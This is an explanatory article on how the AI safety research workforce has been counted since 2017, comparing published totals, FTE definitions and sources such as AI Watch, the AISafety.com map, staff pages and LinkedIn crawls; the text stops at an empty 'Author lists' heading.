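# Counting full-time AI safety researchers: methods and estimates since 2017

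## What the counts are for and what they have said since 2017

People who count the AI safety workforce define AI safety as work to keep advanced AI from causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) uses this definition and excludes more immediate problems such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. Estimates usually divide the field into technical work and governance.

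Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave safely. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives evaluations and interpretability as examples. In evaluations, researchers put a system into a test environment to learn what it can do and what it tends to do. In interpretability, they examine the inside of a neural network to work out how it reaches its decisions. AI governance is research, policy work and advocacy on how companies and governments manage the technology, including who bears liability when a model causes harm, what auditors should test, and who may buy large amounts of computing power. Estimators often call governance work "non-technical". McAleese also put "meta-level" work about the field, such as his own post, in that category.

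The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the amount of work one person does in a full-time week. Two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on AI safety make one FTE. McAleese chose this unit to measure research capacity, and he used "researcher" loosely, for anyone working on the problem. Many published figures are given only as "people", so readers can't tell whether a half-time PhD student counts as one, a half or zero.

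### Why people count

People count AI safety researchers mainly to judge how neglected the field is. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a given amount of money or time does the most good, and it ranks the world's problems by how big, how solvable and how neglected they are. *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, by 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, explains neglectedness in terms of what an extra person can add. McAleese counted researchers for the same reason, taking the value of additional work in an area to be proportional to how neglected it is.

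Suppose the good that a field of *N* people does is *k* log *N*, so that every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. One more person then adds about *k*/*N*. A newcomer to a field of 1,100 adds a bit over a third of what a newcomer to a field of 400 would add, and in a field of 3,000 the share drops to about 13%. Getting the count wrong by a factor of three therefore makes the estimated value of a career wrong by the same factor. In a note to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to resources instead of people. If AI risk and global health were problems of similar scale, and AI risk received 1% of the resources, logarithmic returns would make extra work on AI about 100 times as effective.

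The logarithm is a fairly convenient assumption. 80,000 Hours warns that the most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve, which reduces the advantage of working on them. The formula also treats people as interchangeable. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, thinks a shortage of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers is holding back the field's growth. If he's right, a founder who can employ some of the many applicants existing organisations turn away adds far more than *k*/*N*, and one more junior applicant may add less.

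Other people use the counts to work out how many AI researchers there are for each safety researcher. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay of March 2023, compares 300 full-time technical safety researchers with at least 100,000 researchers in machine learning and AI, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. Todd had used the same 100,000 in a Twitter thread the year before, as a count of people working on AI capabilities, meaning on making AI more powerful. McAleese objected that the true number was far lower, because he would only count people who push the state of the art forward. 80,000 Hours now estimates that probably under 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI. With the 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count, that gives a ratio of at most about 17 to 1. Most of the drop from 300 to 17 comes from counting capabilities researchers more narrowly, so arguments that use the ratio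 need to define capabilities researchers at least as carefully as safety researchers.

The counts also bear on whether the workforce is big enough for the job. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 post compared it with the Human Genome Project, which the commenter put at about 3,000 researchers, and inferred that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. The comparison figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they deserve little weight. Another commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

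### The published totals

Few people have counted AI safety researchers. McAleese did so in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Benjamin Hilton published an estimate for 80,000 Hours in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) and revised it in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth gave one count in the 2021 edition of State of AI, their annual slide report on the industry, and another in *State of AI Report 2022* (2022). The other estimates are single sentences in a tweet, a magazine article and a few forum posts, and most of them are known through a list of past estimates near the top of McAleese's 2022 post.

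| Date of figure | Source | What it covers | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours (second-hand) | AI safety, scope unclear | people | fewer than 100 |
| 2017 | Benjamin Todd, looking back in 2022 | AI safety research groups | researchers | about 30 |
| 2020 | Vox (via McAleese) | technical safety | people, full-time | about 50 |
| 2021 | State of AI | long-term alignment research at 7 organisations | researchers | fewer than 100 |
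| 2021 | A presentation (via McAleese) | technical alignment | people, full-time | fewer than 100 |
| 2021 | Effective altruism community figure (via McAleese) | "highly engaged" members working on AI safety | people | 450 |
| 2022 | Benjamin Todd | AI safety research groups | researchers | about 100 |
| 2022 | Effective Altruism Forum post (via McAleese) | technical safety | people, full-time | 100 to 200 |
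| 2022 | LessWrong post (via McAleese) | technical safety | people, full-time | about 150 |
| August 2022 | Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | reducing existential risk from AI | people | about 300 |
| 2022 | McAleese | 300 technical, 100 non-technical | FTEs | about 400 |
| October 2022 | Benaich and Hogarth | safety research at large AI labs | researchers | about 300 |
| January 2023 | Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | direct work on existential risk from AI | FTEs | about 400 |
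| September 2025 | McAleese | 600 technical, 500 non-technical | FTEs | about 1,100 |
| By January 2026 | 80,000 Hours, problem profile | all major AI risks | people | "a few thousand" |
| By August 2026 | 80,000 Hours, career guide | alignment and control research | people | about 1,000 |
| By October 2026 | Kidd | the AI safety field | FTEs | 2,000 to 4,000 |

All rows above the September 2025 row are historical figures. The third column is the one to read first, because neighbouring rows rarely cover the same thing.

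### What the short estimates rested on

Several of the counts have no recorded method. The 80,000 Hours figure for 2017 circulates without one, and McAleese repeated the Vox figure and both 2022 forum figures without explaining how they were reached.

Todd's 100 at least has visible arithmetic. He reckoned that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each. McAleese's list from the same year makes it possible to see what that multiplication caught. Eleven groups on the list had ten or more technical researchers, and together they came to 152. Todd's picture of the big groups was therefore a little low but recognisable. What it missed was everyone else: ten smaller groups with 45 people between them, and about 80 independents, students and trainees who belonged to none of the listed organisations. Those 125 people were nearly half of McAleese's technical total of 277.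 So a good part of the apparent gap between "100" and "300" in 2022 is a matter of whether the estimator looked past the well-known names. (Todd's 30 for 2017 came from the same thread, and McAleese repeated it without any working.)

McAleese's unnamed "presentation", which counted fewer than 100 people in 2021, is probably State of AI itself, since the number, year and subject all match. Benaich and Hogarth's team did its own research for the slide, which covers seven leading organisations, a mix of companies and university groups. A note under the chart restricts the figure to long-term alignment research, excluding broader safety work on nearer-term issues. If this is the presentation McAleese meant, his summary left out the limit to seven organisations and presented their count as a worldwide estimate.

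In the summary near the front of the same slide deck, State of AI puts the number of researchers working full-time on AI safety at the major AI labs at fewer than 50. This is consistent with "fewer than 100" if the smaller number covers only the companies and the university groups make up the rest, but that is a guess about what the team meant by "major AI labs".

The 2022 edition's figure is harder to reconcile with other estimates. Benaich and Hogarth estimated that large AI labs had 300 safety researchers, compared with under 100 the year before, which looks like a tripling in twelve months. McAleese's list for 2022 had only 55 technical researchers at the three labs itmentioned, with 20 at DeepMind, 20 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic, and even the upper ends of his ranges total only 150. The 300 probably either used a much broader definition of safety or was an estimate for the whole field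 that the announcement mislabeled. Either way, it isn't evidence that the labs tripled their safety teams.

McAleese reported that about 2,000 people were "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement in 2021 and that 450 of them worked on AI safety. That is more than four times the usual figure for that year, even though it covers only one community. The most likely explanation is that the figure included people whom the other estimators left out, such as part-timers, students and support staff. Nobody seems to have followed this up, and the low figures continued to circulate.

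Hilton's estimate of 300 for 80,000 Hours drew on AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field, and had a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. That range is wide enough to deserve more attention than the central estimate. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 post said AI Watch was the only source they could find for the figure. Less than five months later, Hilton raised it to 400, which was a revised estimate, not evidence of a hundred new hires. His post links to McAleese's, so their two estimates of 400 shouldn't count as independent measurements.

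### Totals since September 2025

McAleese's 1,100 is the most recent total calculated by adding up FTE numbers from a published list of organisations. Higher figures have been published since, but none came with such a list.

80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks. The passage cites McAleese's analysis, so it dates from late September 2025 at the earliest. It appears in a profile that replaced Hilton's 2022 article (Qureshi, 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*). Part of the difference is scope, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, because not all of the few thousand work on the profile's subject, the danger of AI systems seeking power. 80,000 Hours also says that McAleese only included organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety, which isn't quite right.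 His list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the European AI Office, which is the largest non-technical entry at 50 FTEs. None of the three uses AI safety as its brand. A better objection is that he could only count organisations he had thought of and may have put some of them too low. One commenter, for instance, put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, where McAleese had 30.

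Kidd gave his figure of 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs in passing, without a breakdown, while explaining why rejected applicants have so few other places to go in AI safety compared with people whom Google or Harvard turns down. It still deserves more weight than most passing remarks, because MATS supplies the field with researchers and Kidd shared data on organisations with McAleese for the 2025 count. He knows roughly what went into the 1,100, yet his figure is about two to four times as high. It seems reasonable to treat 1,100 as close to a lower bound for 2025, and the low thousands as an informed guess that nobody has yet supported with a list.

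The low outlier also comes from 80,000 Hours, whose career guide puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at around 1,000. (Alignment means getting AI systems to act as intended, and control means safeguards in case they don't.) The supporting note cites McAleese's count of 1,100, but 500 of those are policy staff, advocates and other non-technical workers, so only the other 600 fit the guide's description. The guide's figure and the "a few thousand" on another 80,000 Hours page are not estimates of the same workforce.

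### How old figures outlive their date

In March 2024 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum called Vaipan asked what had happened to the "only 400 people" number "dated from 2020", and whether anyone had redone the calculation now that so many new organisations had been founded. The number was from 2022, and two years later people were still repeating it as a current estimate. The figure in circulation for 2020 was Vox's 50, which covered only technical work.

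McAleese answered the question himself by applying the 28% annual growth rate from his 2022 model to the year and a half that had passed, which raised the estimate from 400 to about 580. He added that he suspected academia had grown faster than the new organisations close to effective altruism, and that the real number could be much higher. No new count appeared until he made one in September 2025, so for about three years the only totals available were the old figure and projections from it.

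The estimated growth rate depends on the date assigned to the earlier count. An increase from 400 to 1,100 implies growth of about 40% a year if the 400 is for 2022, but only about 22% if it is for 2020. Using the wrong earlier figure also distorts the comparison. The current 80,000 Hours profile gives the organisation's estimate of 300 for 2022 and then McAleese's 1,100, omitting Hilton's revision to 400. This implies that the workforce nearly quadrupled, whereas McAleese's own two counts differ by a factor of 2.75.

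## Deciding who counts

McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* originally listed 93 people doing non-technical work. A reader reviewed the list and cut it to 42. Most of the cuts concerned who should count rather than how many people an organisation employed. The reader argued that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, doesn't focus on AI safety, so at most a few of the ten people listed there should count. Two other organisations mainly ran programmes and supported outside researchers, and had no full-time researchers of their own. After adding two organisations that McAleese had left out, the reader reached about 55. McAleese took some of the advice, raised other entries and ended at 86.

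Anyone counting AI safety researchers has to decide what unit to use, which purposes and jobs qualify, whether to include people in training, and whether to count a whole organisation or only the part that works on safety. The table shows what Hilton and McAleese decided. McAleese gave no inclusion rules in his 2025 post, so the last column comes from his list and his replies to readers.

| Choice | Hilton, 2023 | McAleese, 2022 | McAleese, 2025 |
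|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | FTEs | FTEs | FTEs, guessed from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications |
| Purpose | only time spent directly on existential risk from AI | reducing existential risk from advanced AI | no written rule; takes in security, jailbreaks, misuse and broad AI policy |
| Role | researchers, engineers and other direct staff; support staff separate | "researcher" means anyone working on the problem | staff of safety organisations, including advocates |
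| Stage | nobody who is still building skills | trainees, master's and PhD students included | no written rule |
| Organisation | the part working directly on existential risk | the people working full-time on safety | a guessed share of each broad organisation |

### People or full-time equivalents

A count of full-time staff excludes part-timers, while a count in full-time equivalents (FTEs) includes their hours. In 2022 McAleese stated both rules in turn, and used FTEs when readers disputed his figure of 10 for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. One reader had heard that Epoch had about three FTEs, and another thought it had at least five. McAleese replied that he would count each part-timer as roughly half a person, and settled on 4.

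An FTE count also depends on the period it covers. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, a definition from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), divides the hours someone spends on research during a reference period, usually a calendar year, by the hours people conventionally work in that period. Someone who works on AI safety full-time from June to August is therefore a quarter of an FTE for the year, but someone counting from the staff page in July would record one FTE. McAleese's 2025 entries are closer to the July count. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications and then made what he called an intuitive guess, so an entry of 20 FTEs may well mean 20 people listed on a web page.

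Official statisticians avoid the ambiguity by publishing both headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTEs). The OECD, which sets the standards in this area, gives both for research staff, by sector and occupation, in *Research and Development Statistics* (2022). Nobody has done this for AI safety, so nobody knows how much of the field is part-time.

### Existential risk or any harm from AI

Hilton deliberately used the narrowest rule, counting only the time people spent on work related to existential risk. He left out wider AI safety and AI ethics work, even where it might help indirectly. He also left out people trying to prevent war between great powers, improve how institutions make decisions, or build the effective altruism movement, although success at any of these could change the odds of an AI catastrophe.

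McAleese started from a similar definition in 2022, but by 2025 his list was broader. A reader asked him whether it covered only misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or any catastrophic risk. He answered that most of the technical FTEs were in empirical work on language models, including alignment, robustness and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and that this work is relevant to misuse as well as misalignment.

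Removing his "AI security" category would cut only five organisations and 21 FTEs, about 3% of the technical total. The larger categories contain harder cases. A team that makes chatbots resist jailbreaks protects its employer from embarrassment in the short term and may also stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon. Staff pages don't show how the team's hours are split between these purposes, so anyone applying a strict purpose rule has to guess what percentage to count.

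Hilton gave a wide 90% interval for direct work, 200 to 1,000, to cover uncertainty about the definition as well as about staff numbers. That is honest, but better staff data could remove only part of that uncertainty. Someone who chooses a definition before counting can give a narrower range, and readers who disagree with the definition can see what it is.

### Researchers, engineers, advocates and support staff

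Hilton's direct total includes researchers, engineers and other staff who he thought worked directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. He left out machine learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that have a different main purpose. This exclusion matters most at AI companies, where safety teams run experiments on models that other engineers built to sell. Without a rule like this, much of ordinary AI development would count as safety work.

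Hilton separately estimated that there were about 800 support staff, in what he called "complementary roles". Adding them to the 400 direct workers triples the total to about 1,200. For each organisation in the AI Watch database with enough data, he calculated the fraction of 2022 staff who were researchers. He then averaged these fractions and used the result to estimate the number of support workers from the number of direct workers. The estimate had a mean of 770 and a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

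The lower limit can't be right, because two people couldn't do the payroll, recruitment and event planning for the whole field. It comes from combining a ratio that varied enormously between organisations with standard probability curves. Some people may also have been counted twice. The ratio separated researchers from everyone else, but the direct total already included engineers and other non-researchers, so a campaigner whom AI Watch doesn't label as a researcher could be in both the 400 and the 800. The 1,200 is useful mainly as a warning that support staff could outnumber everyone else in the count.

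The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, takes a middle course. It counts as research personnel the researchers, technicians and support staff who contribute directly to projects, including people who administer a project's money. It excludes central finance and personnel departments, cleaners, security guards and canteen workers. Under this definition, Hilton's total would fall between 400 and 1,200, though his data can't show where.

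McAleese's treatment of support work changed between his two counts. In 2022 he removed the two support organisations from the non-technical list because they had no full-time researchers. His 2025 technical list includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a training programme, and 18 at Constellation, which runs an incubator for new safety organisations. Many of those 38 would probably count as complementary workers under Hilton's rules.

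Advocacy grew in the same way. In 2022 McAleese headed his non-technical table "research organizations", and a reader objected to the Future of Life Institute's entry because the institute's website had no research section. By 2025 his advocacy category had nine organisations and 79 of the 489 non-technical FTEs, including 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Counting advocates is reasonable, and Hilton did it too, but when non-technical work goes from 100 to 500 FTEs, the later figure includes campaigners whom a table of researchers would have left out.

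The role rule also determines what a total can be compared with. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) compares the "few thousand" people focused on the main risks from advanced AI with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Those figures count everyone on the payroll, including accountants and receptionists, so the fair counterpart in Hilton's numbers would be the 1,200, not the 400. AI safety would still look small, but three times larger than if the 400 were used.

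### Trainees, fellows and PhD students

The largest row in McAleese's 2022 technical table is "Other", which counts 80 independent researchers, trainees and students outside the organisations he listed. He found them by looking up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, in the previous six months. He didn't say how many were trainees, though one reader recalled that MATS alone had about 31 fellows that summer. Dropping the whole row would reduce the technical total from 277 to 197. Excluding trainees would give a total somewhere between the two, or a little lower if the PhD students in professors' research groups were also excluded.

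Hilton's rule excluded people who were still building skills, but he may not have applied it everywhere. One of his inputs was McAleese's 2022 list, which he adjusted to fit his own categories. His adjusted technical estimate had a mean of 267, barely below McAleese's 277, so he seems to have kept most of the trainees.

The choice of whom to count matters far more now than it did in 2022. Technical research fellowships may graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, according to a provisional figure from unpublished research. If each fellow counted as one researcher, they would outnumber the 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 estimate by at least three to one. If each fellow worked full-time for three months, the group would add 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, roughly doubling that estimate. Hilton's rule would exclude the fellows if they are all still learning.

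It seems better to count trainees by the work they do than by their title. One fellow may spend ten weeks reading papers while another spends ten weeks running experiments for a publication, and only the second adds much research capacity. It also seems better to list trainees on a separate line so that readers can exclude them. The OECD's manual likewise has separate guidance for doctoral and master's students.

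### The relevant share of an organisation

An organisation's count can depend heavily on whether everyone who works there is included. In 2022 McAleese first estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, had 10 AI safety researchers, with an upper limit of 70 and low confidence. The centre's website listed 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, but many of them also worked elsewhere, so he cut the estimate to 5. A reader then found only five people on the page who seemed relevant. McAleese had already counted one of them at another Cambridge centre, and another didn't seem focused on safety. His final estimate was 4.

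In the 2025 list the same centre has 25 FTEs. A staff member objected that this figure covered a very broad range of work on AI governance, ethics and the humanities, and that maybe a quarter of it was relevant to governing transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution). The relevant part was mainly a group that does technical evaluations and advises policymakers on the results, plus another working on AI risk.

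A quarter of the 25 FTEs in 2025 is about 6, up from 4 in 2022, or growth of about half in three years. Counting the whole centre in both years gives slower growth, from something like 21 fellows to 25 FTEs, although the units don't quite match. The sixfold rise from 4 to 25 appears only when the count includes just the relevant share in 2022 but close to the whole centre in 2025.

McAleese replied that he had guessed a share for each non-technical organisation and might have overestimated some of them. The staff member expected a similar problem at other broad institutes and named the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. If only a quarter of the FTEs were relevant at Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace, CSET and the AI Now Institute, another broad policy group, their combined count would fall from 75 to 19 and the non-technical total from 489 to about 433. Applying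 the same fraction to the European AI Office's 50 FTEs would bring the total below 400. The quarter is one person's guess about one centre, so these figures are only a rough indication of how much the total could change.

Every estimate counts only a share of a company's employees, because counting all of them would make the total useless. OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees in 2025, and McAleese counted 25 of them.

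### What a headcount can stand for

McAleese wanted his FTEs to measure research capacity, so in 2022 he also asked whether twice as many researchers would produce twice as much. He used Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unevenly people publish. Under this law, the number of people with *X* publications is *Y* = *C*/*X*ⁿ, where *C* is the number with exactly one publication and *n* is a constant, usually about 2. He found that *n* = 2.3 fitted the Alignment Forum best. With 80 people who had written one post, the formula gives about 16 with two posts and 6 with three.

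Doubling *C* doubles each of these groups, and so doubles the total number of posts. McAleese concluded that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers, but the formula gives that result for any data if *n* stays the same as the field grows. The calculation doesn't test whether *n* will stay the same. New researchers could be less productive than the early ones, or could run short of supervisors. McAleese warned that more posts needn't mean faster progress, and that extra researchers help most when people can work on parts of a problem in parallel.

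AI agents that do research are a newer reason to doubt that the number of researchers tracks research capacity. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in smaller language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and building on whatever scored best on a set of public tests. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

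An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960 plus computing time, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

This doesn't make an agent equivalent to some number of researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it looks better than a typical attempt would. A public test could score success on these tasks, but much of alignment research has no such test. Anthropic sees the result as support for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. People would still have to choose or build the tests.

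Even so, for work that tests can score, a team of five people with a large computing budget in 2026 can try far more ideas than the same five people could in 2022. An FTE total can still show how many people have chosen to work on the problem, which is what someone judging neglectedness mostly wants to know. As a measure of research capacity it is getting worse, and counting agents as staff wouldn't repair it, because nobody has an agreed rate for converting one into the other. (Chen and colleagues did their work during Anthropic's fellowship programme, so a count that excludes every fellow would also miss some of the people who produce this kind of research.)

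### Rules a new count should publish

- State the unit and the period it covers. Give both people and FTEs where the data allow.
- Define the purpose in one sentence, then name a few borderline organisations and say which way each one went.
- Give researchers and engineers, policy staff, advocates and support staff a line each, with a total before and after support staff.
- Put trainees and students on their own line, and count them by the research they do and the months they spend on it.
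- For each organisation, give the whole staff, the share counted and the reason for that share.
- Count a person with two affiliations once, or split their time between the two.
- Leave AI agents out of the total, and report spending on them separately if organisations disclose it.
- Before comparing the total with an older one, apply the new rules to the older list and publish that result too.

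## Finding the people: directories, maps, staff pages and LinkedIn

Estimators have used seven kinds of source to find AI safety researchers, and each one misses or adds different people.

| Source | What it records | Use in a count | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directory | names, employers, job titles, some dates | a first list of names | high for listed organisations, because former and support staff stay in; low for independents and interns |
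| Landscape map | organisations, programmes and websites | a checklist of places to look up | gives no staff numbers; misses people outside the listed organisations |
| Staff page | whoever an organisation chooses to show | a headcount for one organisation | high at universities that list affiliates; low for interns, contractors and secretive companies |
| LinkedIn | the jobs people say they have | company size, or a search for safety staff | high for a whole organisation; low for safety staff with generic titles |
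| Insiders | what someone inside or close to an organisation knows | correcting a single entry | either way, depending on their definition of safety |
| Author lists | people who have published on safety | company teams and independents | high, because of occasional authors and people already counted; low for those who don't publish |
| AI search tools | organisations that match a description | finding organisations to add | low for groups that use another label or language |

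### AI Watch

Issa Rice began building AI Watch, the public database that Hilton used, on 23 October 2017. Each record covers one position and gives the person, employer, job title and sometimes start and end dates. Rice and a few contributors enter the records by hand. The contributor instructions in AI Watch's code repository suggest archived copies of team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook as sources.

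On AI Watch's *About* page, Rice says the site has no firm criteria for inclusion but describes its usual practices. People qualify through public work on AI safety that adds something new, and a Facebook post or a substantial comment on someone else's blog can be enough. Organisations qualify by stating an interest in AI safety. If an organisation builds general-purpose AI or studies several kinds of catastrophe, Rice tries to add only the people who work on AI safety, but adds everyone if it isn't clear who they are. The site includes office managers but not funders.

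The rule about adding everyone has a large effect on the counts for AI companies. The front page of Rice's *AI Watch*, last updated on 16 June 2024, lists 363 people under OpenAI. McAleese's 2022 estimate for OpenAI was 30, with 20 technical researchers and 10 people in governance.

The same page has 9,061 positions, of which 6,172 have no end date. The second number probably overstates how many people were working in AI safety in 2024. For his January 2023 estimate, Hilton went through the database organisation by organisation and estimated 196 FTEs in technical safety and 151 in governance and strategy, or 347 in total. That is one FTE for about every 18 positions without an end date. The two figures are about a year and a half apart, but only 566 positions have a start date in 2023 or 2024, so new hires probably explain little of the gap.

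Much of the gap must come from missing end dates. Rice says dates are hard to find, so a blank can mean that the person still works there or that nobody has looked up when they left. The rest comes from counting whole companies, office staff and people who spend only part of their time on safety. These are hard to filter out because 8,149 of the positions have no label for how they relate to AI safety, and only 49 are labelled "technical research". Hilton had to use his own judgement, so his 90% intervals are wide (76 to 536 for technical work and 51 to 359 for governance).

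AI Watch also misses people. Rice thought it covered the main organisations and that most of the missing people were individual researchers, former staff and interns, whom few organisations list on their team pages. This fits Hilton's two estimates of technical FTEs, 196 from AI Watch and 267 from McAleese's 2022 list. The gap is about the size of McAleese's row of 80 independents, trainees and students. For governance, AI Watch gave the higher figure, 151 against 81, perhaps because it includes whole institutes that McAleese counted only in part.

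AI Watch is out of date. It lists 931 positions with a start date in 2021, 717 in 2022 and 534 in 2023. The field was growing over that period, so the fall reflects data entry rather than hiring. Rice explains that the current funder pays mostly for updates to organisations already on the site, along with some new effective altruist ones. Many of the field's new jobs are at new organisations, so AI Watch will miss much of the growth.

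Unlike the later lists, AI Watch gives names, so anyone can download the data, check an entry against an archived staff page, and correct the dates. People have also relied on it more than they may realise. A reader of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* noticed that effective altruism's official introduction also gave about 300 people working on AI safety and cited AI Watch among its sources. The 80,000 Hours figure of 300 drew on the same database, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

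### The AISafety.com map

A map of the field avoids some of these problems by not listing staff. The Map of AI Existential Safety came out in 2023, after the nonprofit Nonlinear offered a bounty for it. Readers could suggest corrections to the public spreadsheet behind it. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a redesigned version at AISafety.com in April 2025. The new map sorts its listings into 16 categories: advocacy, blogs, capabilities research, career support, conceptual research, empirical research, forecasting, funding, governance, newsletters, podcasts, research support, resources, strategy, training and education, and video. Discontinued projects go into a "graveyard".

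The version of the map dated 25 March 2026 has about 310 listings. Going by the first category given for each, 57 do conceptual or empirical research, 31 work on governance, 47 are blogs, newsletters, podcasts or video channels, and 33 are funders or guides to funding. The listings also differ in size. One is a deck of flashcards, and another is the European AI Office, for which McAleese counted 50 FTEs in 2025.

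Multiplying the number of listings by an average staff size would give a meaningless headcount, because some listings are single people, such as the independent researcher John Wentworth, and others are parts of the same organisation. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has separate entries for itself, its fellowships and its podcast. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, and the research group he runs also have separate entries.

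The map is much better as a checklist for finding organisations that other lists miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit in Washington, is on the map but not in McAleese's 2025 list. It has 34 employees, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks estimating the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation for MATS. If all 34 were counted, it would have been the third-largest of McAleese's 45 non-technical organisations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI are also on the map but not in his list.

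A listing doesn't prove that anyone works there, though. The contractor found many websites that someone seemed to have started enthusiastically and then abandoned, leaving only a statement of the problem and a contact address. One of these groups may have been active in private, so even an apparently abandoned site is weak evidence that work has stopped. The map can also be out of date, as it still lists New York University's Alignment Research Group, which McAleese recorded as closed in 2024.

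### Staff pages and insiders

For his first count, McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*:

1. web pages listing all the researchers at an organisation
2. people who work there
3. authors scraped from publications and forum posts
4. LinkedIn's estimates of how many employees an organisation has

Staff pages are the best source for a small nonprofit that does only safety research. The number takes a minute to check, and there is little doubt about what the people listed do. A university centre's page is much harder to use because it may also list visitors, advisers and professors who work full-time in another department. One reader found many affiliates, advisers and co-founders on the AI page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but only about three research staff. McAleese counted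 three full-time researchers and four research affiliates there, and lowered his estimate from 5 to 3. Another reader said that many of the people on the website of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI didn't do safety research.

Staff pages can also lead to undercounts. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* found that Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has an estimated 50 employees and a website with little more than a 217-word manifesto and a link for applicants. A count based on that website would include nobody. More open organisations also often leave interns and contractors off their staff pages, and the contractor who counted the AI safety workforce for the *Notes* was missing from that count.

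Insiders can correct such mistakes, but their answers depend on how they interpret the question. A reader told McAleese in 2022 that AI Impacts, a small research group, had exactly five non-technical people. Its website listed two researchers and two support staff, and McAleese's estimate was three. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the reader may have counted support staff and someone who wasn't yet on the website.

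Second-hand knowledge is harder to use. Another reader had heard "on good word" that CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had well under ten researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept his estimate of 10, citing a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 people around them, and more than 20 publications so far that year, about half of them on AI governance. That was fair, since the reader gave no evidence, but the reader's source may well have been right about how people spent their time. An estimator who gets a correction like this could ask for a list of names or teams, which would show whether the disagreement is about staff numbers or about what counts as safety.

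### LinkedIn and web crawls

LinkedIn is a reasonable source for estimating how many people work at a company but a poor one for estimating how many work on safety. "Member of technical staff", a common job title at AI companies, could belong to a safety researcher or to someone making the next model faster. Profiles can also be out of date, because they depend on people updating them.

A newer approach combines LinkedIn with other public web sources. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), the London firm Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other sources. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of those 373, 119 were at Anthropic.

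McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated in September 2025 that Anthropic had 40 safety FTEs, a third of the Glass.ai figure. When a reader asked why the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small, McAleese said that one of his methods was to estimate the size of the team behind a company's research agendas and publications. He was trying to count teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and he conceded that many other employees might do some safety work. Glass.ai looked for individuals and defined safety more broadly, including security and protecting users' mental health. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and are often outsiders. Hiring in the months between the two estimates could explain some of the difference, but the method and definition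 probably explain more.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint that the estimates were too low, but all three declined to give their own. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI. A crawl may plausibly miss safety staff with generic titles. But the companies also benefit from looking more committed to safety, and only they have the payroll data that could settle the question. Without that data, 373 is better evidence than a guess based on publications, but it is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because the wide definition raises the count and missing staff with generic titles lowers it.

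### Author lists

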